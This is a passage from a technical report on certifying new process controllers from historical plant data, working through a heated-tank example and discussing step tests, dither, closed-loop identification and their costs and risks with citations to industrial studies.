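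ρ(new controller) ≥ ρ(historical practice) − average of 2κσ / (1 − γ)

where σ refers to historical actions at the states that the new controller visits.

This arithmetic is only illustrative. The paper uses γ = 0.9 and reports a median σ of 4.3 on held-out logged runs. With κ = 3, the permitted loss is 2 × 3 × 4.3 / 0.1 = 258. Once the reactor is steady, the reward is at most 50 per step, so the discounted return is at most about 500. The bound would allow the new controller to lose more than half of that.

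Such a bound would still rule out a thermal runaway, because the failed runs typically lost more than 1,000 points per step, but it is too loose to certify an improvement in steady operation. Lowering κ to 0.5 would reduce the permitted loss to 43, but the assumption about the critic's error would be much harder to believe. Far from the data, σ rises to about 481, and with κ = 3 the permitted loss would be nearly 29,000.

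The paper calls the bound a "heuristic justification", not a performance guarantee. At κ = 3, if the model is well calibrated, the cautious score for an action chosen in advance would be below the true return 99.87% of the time. But the controller picks the highest-scoring of several hundred actions, which favours actions the critic overrates. The derivation also assumes that historical practice depends only on the current state, but a PI controller's output also depends on past errors.

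### Which assumptions the historian can check

All these guarantees depend on the real plant belonging to a set of plausible plants, and only some of the assumptions that define the set can be tested with logged data.

| Assumption | What logged data can test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Linear response | Whether prediction errors look random across the logged range | The response outside that range |
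| Sign and size of the valve's effect | Both, if the valve moved for reasons unrelated to the disturbances | In the tank's log, every combination of a and b with the same a − b |
| Complete state | Whether errors are correlated in time, a sign of a missing variable | Variables that happened to stay constant |
| Limit on disturbances | The size of past disturbances | Rare events that have not yet happened |
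| Similar actions have similar returns | Accuracy on held-out runs | Returns for actions far from the log |
| Unchanging plant | Past changes in closed-loop behaviour | Future changes, and changes in a and b that cancel out under the incumbent |

The reactor study shows how little a held-out test can reveal about a new controller. Critics trained with a second kernel matched those trained with the first on held-out returns. Both explained about 98% of the variance, and their 95% prediction intervals contained 94% of the returns. In closed loop, however, the controller had no failures with the first kernel in 60 runs with κ between 0.5 and 3. With the second, it failed in 12 of 15 runs at κ = 0.25 and settled 2 K above the temperature setpoint at κ = 3. The two versions were also trained differently, so the kernel may not be the only cause, but the difference in performance did not show up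 in the historical runs.

For the tank, the crucial assumption is the effect of the steam valve, which an engineer could estimate without the log. If the tank holds 10 tonnes of water, b = 0.00416 corresponds to about 0.08 kg of extra steam per minute for each unit of valve opening. A flow meter or the valve's data sheet could roughly confirm that figure. Heat losses and a worn valve would make the estimate less accurate, but the gain-2 candidate can tolerate a threefold error.

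## Step tests and dither: what deliberate excitation restores and risks

If an engineer can't determine what a valve does from the log or the physics, they can move it and observe the effect. A step test is a planned series of such moves. Dither is a small random variation that the engineer adds to the controller's output or setpoint while the controller keeps running. Both make the valve move for reasons unrelated to the disturbances, and the heated tank's log contains no moves of that kind.

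Chemical plants already run such tests routinely, because model predictive control (MPC) needs a process model. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, write that testing the plant and fitting the model often take more than half the time of an MPC project. Even for models that only estimate product quality from other measurements, they prefer test data to historical data, which typically contain too little excitation.

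### How engineers run a test

In a manual test, two or three skilled engineers work shifts around the clock, usually moving one input at a time. Harmse's *Automated closed loop step testing of process units*, a patent held by the software company Aspen Technology, describes the weaknesses of this method. Engineers keep the steps small to avoid breaking a limit. They also tend to move inputs in a fixed order and correct for disturbances as they go, which brings back some of the correlation the test was supposed to remove. *Closed-loop Identification of an Industrial Extrusion Process* (Meintanis, Halikias and colleagues, 2017) still describes manual steps in single variables as current industrial practice, and reports using them on an extruder for powder coatings.

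A pseudo-random binary signal switches an input between two levels on a schedule that looks random but repeats. Each input can have its own schedule, so several can move at once. Because the inputs sometimes all push an output in the same direction, Harmse says engineers have to divide the step size by the number of inputs.

That division lengthens the test, because the precision of an estimated effect depends on the test time multiplied by the squared amplitude. An engineer who tests m inputs in turn gives each one 1/m of the time at full amplitude. Moving them all together at 1/m of the amplitude gives each the whole time but only 1/m² of the squared amplitude, so the joint test takes m times as long for the same precision. A joint test saves time only if the inputs affect different outputs, or if something else keeps the outputs within their limits.

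In a multivariable closed-loop test, a predictive controller is used to keep the plant within limits. Darby and colleagues describe a method, published by Kalafatis and others in 2006, that makes the test moves as large as possible while keeping the predicted outputs within preset limits. If a critical variable exceeds its limit by more than a safety margin, Harmse's version suspends the test, brings the plant back towards the middle of its range, and then resumes. Harmse argues that such a test can run mostly unsupervised.

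The controller needs an initial model to make these predictions. Harmse accepts a rough one but requires the signs of the responses to be correct. For the tank, the log cannot show the sign of the valve's effect, so it would have to come from physics or a few manual step changes.

Reported step tests vary widely in length. *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (Control Global, 2007) describes a closed-loop test of 21 inputs on the crude oil unit of Tesoro's refinery in Mandan, North Dakota, which took four days plus one for modelling. Earlier tests had taken 21 days without the modelling. The engineers agreed the step sizes with the operators and checked the model every six hours. These figures come from a talk at a software vendor's conference, and the article does not compare the accuracy of the old and new models. *Multivariable step testing for MPC projects reduces crude unit testing time*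 (Craik, Harmse and Kalafatis) and *Increase MPC project efficiency* (Zhu and Butoyi) also report shorter tests. In both cases, some of the writers had helped to develop the methods used.

A faster process takes far less time to test. Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023), in *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*, tested a reactor at Eastman Chemical's plant in Kingsport, Tennessee, in about eight hours. They raised or lowered the setpoints of three controlled variables in all eight combinations, for half an hour each, with half-hour rests between. With the new model, the controller's average tracking cost was 38% lower than with the old one. They ran the two models on different days, so different disturbances may explain some of the improvement.

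### Six days of dither on the tank

Suppose the engineer adds dither d(t) with variance s² to the tank's valve position, so that u(t) = −y(t) + d(t). Substituting this into the tank equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − b)·y(t) + b·d(t) + e(t)

Now b is the coefficient of a variable of its own. If the dither is white, meaning independent from minute to minute, it is unrelated to the present temperature, and the estimate of b after N minutes has variance

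var(b̂) = var(e) / (N·s²)

If the temperature has a standard deviation of one degree, var(e) is 0.0166. The valve's ordinary travel then has a standard deviation of one unit, so dither of the same size has s = 1. The standard error is 0.129/√N, which falls to a third of b after about 8,600 minutes, or six days.

As shown earlier, the gain-2 candidate can be certified if b is known to be positive. With δ = 0.05, the engineer can approve it if the estimate of b is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. After six days of dither, this would happen 91% of the time, compared with at most 5% for any valid procedure that uses the undithered log. If the cost also includes valve movement, b must exceed 0.0012, and it takes 12 days of dither to reach the same 91% chance of approval.

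Amplitude matters more than time, because halving the dither stretches six days to 24 and quartering it stretches them to 96. The industrial guidelines favour large moves for this reason. Darby and colleagues aim for a signal at least six times as large as the noise. If that is a ratio of amplitudes and the tank's controller is off, the engineer would have to move the valve by eight or nine units, which would eventually change the temperature by eight or nine degrees.

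### Why real tests switch more slowly

Darby and colleagues recommend holding each level for between 10% and 125% of the settling time, and for about a third of it on average. The tank takes about 16 hours to settle without control, so the average hold would be about 320 minutes. Rivera (2014), in *Interactive Closed-Loop System Identification Using ITCLI*, designs a signal for a process with a time constant of about one minute. If that signal were scaled up to the tank, its shortest hold would also be 320 minutes and one full cycle would take 80 hours.

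The table compares fast and slow signals that switch between one unit above and one unit below the controller's output.

| Signal | Time to fix the sign of b to three standard errors | Increase in temperature variance | Valve travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random level every minute | 6.0 days | 0.1% | 10 times normal |
| Random switching, average hold 320 minutes | 6.4 days | 14% | 6% above normal |

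In this idealised tank, fast dither is better in every respect except valve travel. Real plants differ in ways that favour slow switching:

- A one-unit move held for a minute changes the temperature by only 0.004 degrees, which many thermometers cannot resolve. The slow signal moves the temperature about 12 times as much as the fast one.
- Valves stick, so small, frequent moves may not happen at all. Darby and colleagues advise making moves large enough to overcome the sticking.
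- The tank model has only two coefficients, so the effect of one minute determines the eventual effect. In a plant of unknown order, the engineer has to hold some moves until the process settles.

Feedback also removes part of a slow signal. If the dither holds the valve one unit further open, the tank warms and the controller closes the valve by half a unit. With a gain of 10, it would close it by ten-elevenths of a unit. Rivera describes control action as "eating away" at the excitation and notes that a closed-loop test may need a larger added signal to match an open-loop test.

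In *Model maintenance for Industrial Process Control*, Gugaliya, Ramprasad and colleagues simulated open-loop and closed-loop tests on an oil fractionator. The signal-to-noise ratios of the two product qualities were 86 and 121 in open loop, but 8.6 and 14.2 in closed loop. The test signals also differed, so feedback may not account for the whole drop.

### Which guarantees the new data rescue

Dither makes the importance weights positive, because the incumbent now has some chance of making the candidate's moves, but the weights still grow exponentially with the horizon. With s = 1, the candidate's average valve position typically differs from the incumbent's by one standard deviation of the dither. Most eight-hour shifts would then have weights around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the lower bound would be as uninformative as before.

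Marginal weights, which compare how often the two controllers visit each pair of temperature and valve position, benefit much more. With s = 1 their second moment is still infinite, because at extreme temperatures the candidate makes larger moves than the dither usually produces. With s = 2 it is 1.2, as calculated earlier. An engineer willing to double the dither could therefore estimate the candidate's performance without assuming that the tank is linear, but would still have to estimate the weights.

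For count-based methods, dither adds examples mainly near the incumbent's own actions. Suppose that when the tank is two degrees too hot, the incumbent closes the valve by two units and the candidate would close it by four. With half-unit bins for both variables, six days of dither would give fewer than ten examples of the candidate's move at that temperature. At three degrees too hot, a single example would take several months. Even the smallest plant in the earlier calculation needed 240 billion visits per state-action pair, so dither makes a bound possible, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

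Structured models gain the most, as the six-day calculation showed. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes how Lazic and colleagues controlled fan speeds and water flow in a large, live data centre. Their controller started with little or no prior knowledge and learned a linear model through random exploration within safe limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits the work with a rigorously documented 17.9% reduction in cost. This is strong evidence that short, limited exploration can support a better controller, but the reduction was measured, not guaranteed by a bound computed in advance.

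Dither can test a linear model only over the range the dither covers. In *Model Predictive Control*, McMillan and Weiner quote Darby's advice to test near the expected limits as well as at the normal operating point. Tests near the limits are also the riskiest.

Dither changes the baseline as well. Importance-sampling and count-based methods compare the candidate with the controller that produced the data, which is the incumbent plus dither. Under the earlier cost that includes valve movement, dither raises the incumbent's average from 1.05 to 1.10, so a candidate that only removes the dither would count as an improvement. Setting the performance floor from the undithered log avoids this.

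### What can go wrong

Gugaliya and colleagues call open-loop step tests "prohibitively expensive" and say that they reduce productivity. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* warns of "risking violations of process, equipment, safety, and environmental limits", although it promotes a way of doing without the tests. Alsop (2006), in *Step-Test Free Apc Implementation Using Dynamic Simulation*, says that step tests were not a feasible way to design the controller for a column separating propylene from propane at a Swedish refinery, and used a physical simulation instead. Harmse and Gugaliya and colleagues discuss the risks in general terms, without documenting a particular accident or quantifying lost production.

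The most common loss is product outside its specification. If the tank's product is acceptable within three degrees of the setpoint, the temperature is outside that range for about 27 minutes a week under the incumbent. The slow signal in the table would nearly double that time. A larger excursion could cause a protective system to shut down the plant. Fast dither hardly affects the temperature, but in six days it would move the valve as much as two months of normal operation.

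A step in one loop also disturbs neighbouring loops, whose controllers react, so the measured response includes their reactions. The resulting model may be wrong if the candidate later replaces or retunes those controllers. Darby and colleagues point out that tank levels are harder to keep within bounds during an open-loop test, because a level with no controller keeps rising or falling for as long as the inflow and outflow differ.

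No one can derive an improvement bound for the test itself from the log. On every linear plant that fits the log, dither leaves the tank's closed-loop coefficient at 0.99168, so it cannot make the temperature run away, as the gain-2 candidate would on some of these plants. But dither adds b²s²/0.0166 to the temperature variance, and the log cannot bound this increase because it puts no limit on b.

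An engineer can deal with this by running a small pilot first. One day of dither at a tenth of the full amplitude would typically show, with 95% confidence, that b is at most about 0.07, in which case full dither would raise the temperature variance by at most 30%. The pilot itself has no guarantee, but if the valve's effect were strong enough to make the pilot dangerous, it would also show up quickly in the data.

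Too much caution can also make a test fail. If operators halve the dither and nobody extends the six days, the chance of certifying the candidate falls from 91% to 44%, so more often than not the test disrupts the plant without producing a certificate. Control Global reports that the Mandan engineers wanted operators to be able to block moves or change step sizes. This is sensible, but the historian must then record the signal that reached the valve, because an estimate based on the planned signal would be wrong.

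Choosing which data to keep is a less obvious risk. Darby and colleagues recommend removing periods with plant upsets, such as a pump shutdown. Deleting minutes of data because of how the temperature changed afterwards can bias the estimate. Pausing the dither when the temperature is already high does not, because each later dither value is still independent of the disturbances that follow.

Repeated checking creates a similar problem. Darby and colleagues advise fitting models throughout the test and continuing until they are adequate. As with monthly retesting of a candidate, each check adds a chance of a wrong approval. Checking every six hours for four days means dividing δ by 16, which raises the required margin from 1.6 to 2.7 standard errors.

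### Getting the information more cheaply

Some methods adjust the test signal as the model improves. Hu and colleagues designed one that also limits the signal's effect on the output. At each step, their algorithm uses the current model to find the highest and lowest dither values that would keep this effect within the limit. It then applies whichever should reduce the model's uncertainty more. If neither is acceptable, it adds no dither.

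In simulations, Hu and colleagues found that this signal could match the accuracy of a pseudo-random one while disturbing the output much less. The pseudo-random signal often moved the output by more than 25% of the setpoint. Tighter limits slowed the learning, and the output exceeded them early on, while the model was still poor. These early violations are a serious weakness for a plant like the tank. The first model comes from 200 samples without any added signal, and such data may be unable to determine the valve's effect. The limit also applies only to the movement the dither causes, so an ordinary disturbance on top of it could still push the plant past a safety limit.

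Another approach builds the excitation into MPC. Many predictive controllers have an upper layer that chooses economic targets for the inputs and a lower layer that steers the plant towards them. In *Internal Excitation Approaches for Closed-loop Identification of Processes Controlled by MPC*, Sotomayor and Odloak multiply the economic weights in the upper layer by a random sequence of +1 and −1. The controller then alternates between pushing each input up and pushing it down, within its usual limits. A second version adds dither to the targets instead.

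They compared these with ordinary dither on a simulated refinery column over 4,500 minutes. Ordinary dither generally produced a worse model, with a clear error in one of its steady-state effects. However, the limits are only as reliable as the controller's existing model, and a plant usually needs a new test because that model has become inaccurate.

It is also possible to avoid adding a signal by switching between controllers, which for the tank meant alternating between two gains. Zhu, Yan and Zhu, in *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, switch the penalties that a predictive controller places on moving each input. For m inputs and p outputs, an older theorem requires at least

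k ≥ 1 + m/p

different linear controllers. The tank needs two. Their simulated process has three inputs and two outputs, so it needs three, and switching each penalty between two values gives eight.

Before the main test, Zhu and colleagues try larger penalties, which usually make the controller slower and safer, and then smaller ones if control gets worse. If either works better than the existing setting, the plant may run better during the test than before it, though they concede that this cannot be guaranteed. The method is also slow. Their simulations used 30,000 samples, which would take about three weeks to collect at one a minute. Good control also makes the model harder to check, because the output varies less than the underlying disturbance. Even a perfect model can therefore have a simulation error larger than the variation in the output.

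Bombois and colleagues proposed least-costly experiment design in 2004 as a way to choose the lowest-cost test that gives the accuracy the new controller needs. In the tank, the information from white dither and the total squared temperature error it adds are both proportional to N·s². A short, strong test and a long, gentle one that yield the same information therefore add the same total squared error. The gentle test is better if a single large excursion could trip the plant, and the short one is better if engineers' time is the main expense.

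The choice of signal matters more. For the same information, the slow signal in the table adds about 150 times as much squared temperature error as the fast one, so the better choice depends on how important temperature error is relative to valve wear at the plant. The design also depends on the plant itself, which is unknown, and Hu and colleagues note that fixed designs of this kind need a good initial model.

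Historian data can help plan the test but cannot replace it. Kuntz and colleagues checked their planned setpoint pulses against historical data to make sure they would not harm production. Old records can show which temperatures and flows the plant has tolerated and how large its disturbances usually are.

### Testing the candidate itself

An engineer could also skip the dither and run the candidate. In the tank, a little over six days at a gain of 2 would distinguish the 33% reduction in mean squared error from no change by three standard errors, provided last year's log still represents the incumbent. Alternating the two controllers to guard against drift would take about 15 days on each.

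A direct trial takes about as long as the dither test and does not require a linear model. But it gives evidence about only one candidate, whereas an estimate of b helps assess any gain. The trial is also riskier if the engineer is wrong about the valve's effect. On plant B, where steam cools the tank, the candidate would double the temperature variance, while full dither would raise it by 0.1%. Dither is therefore a sensible first step when the sign of the valve's effect is in doubt, and a supervised trial can follow.

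*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes trials of this kind on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, run with the equipment company Trane Technologies. The researchers trained the new controller offline because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe, then compared it with the existing one in live A/B tests. The new controller only recommended setpoints and handed control back to the existing logic whenever it found no safe action.
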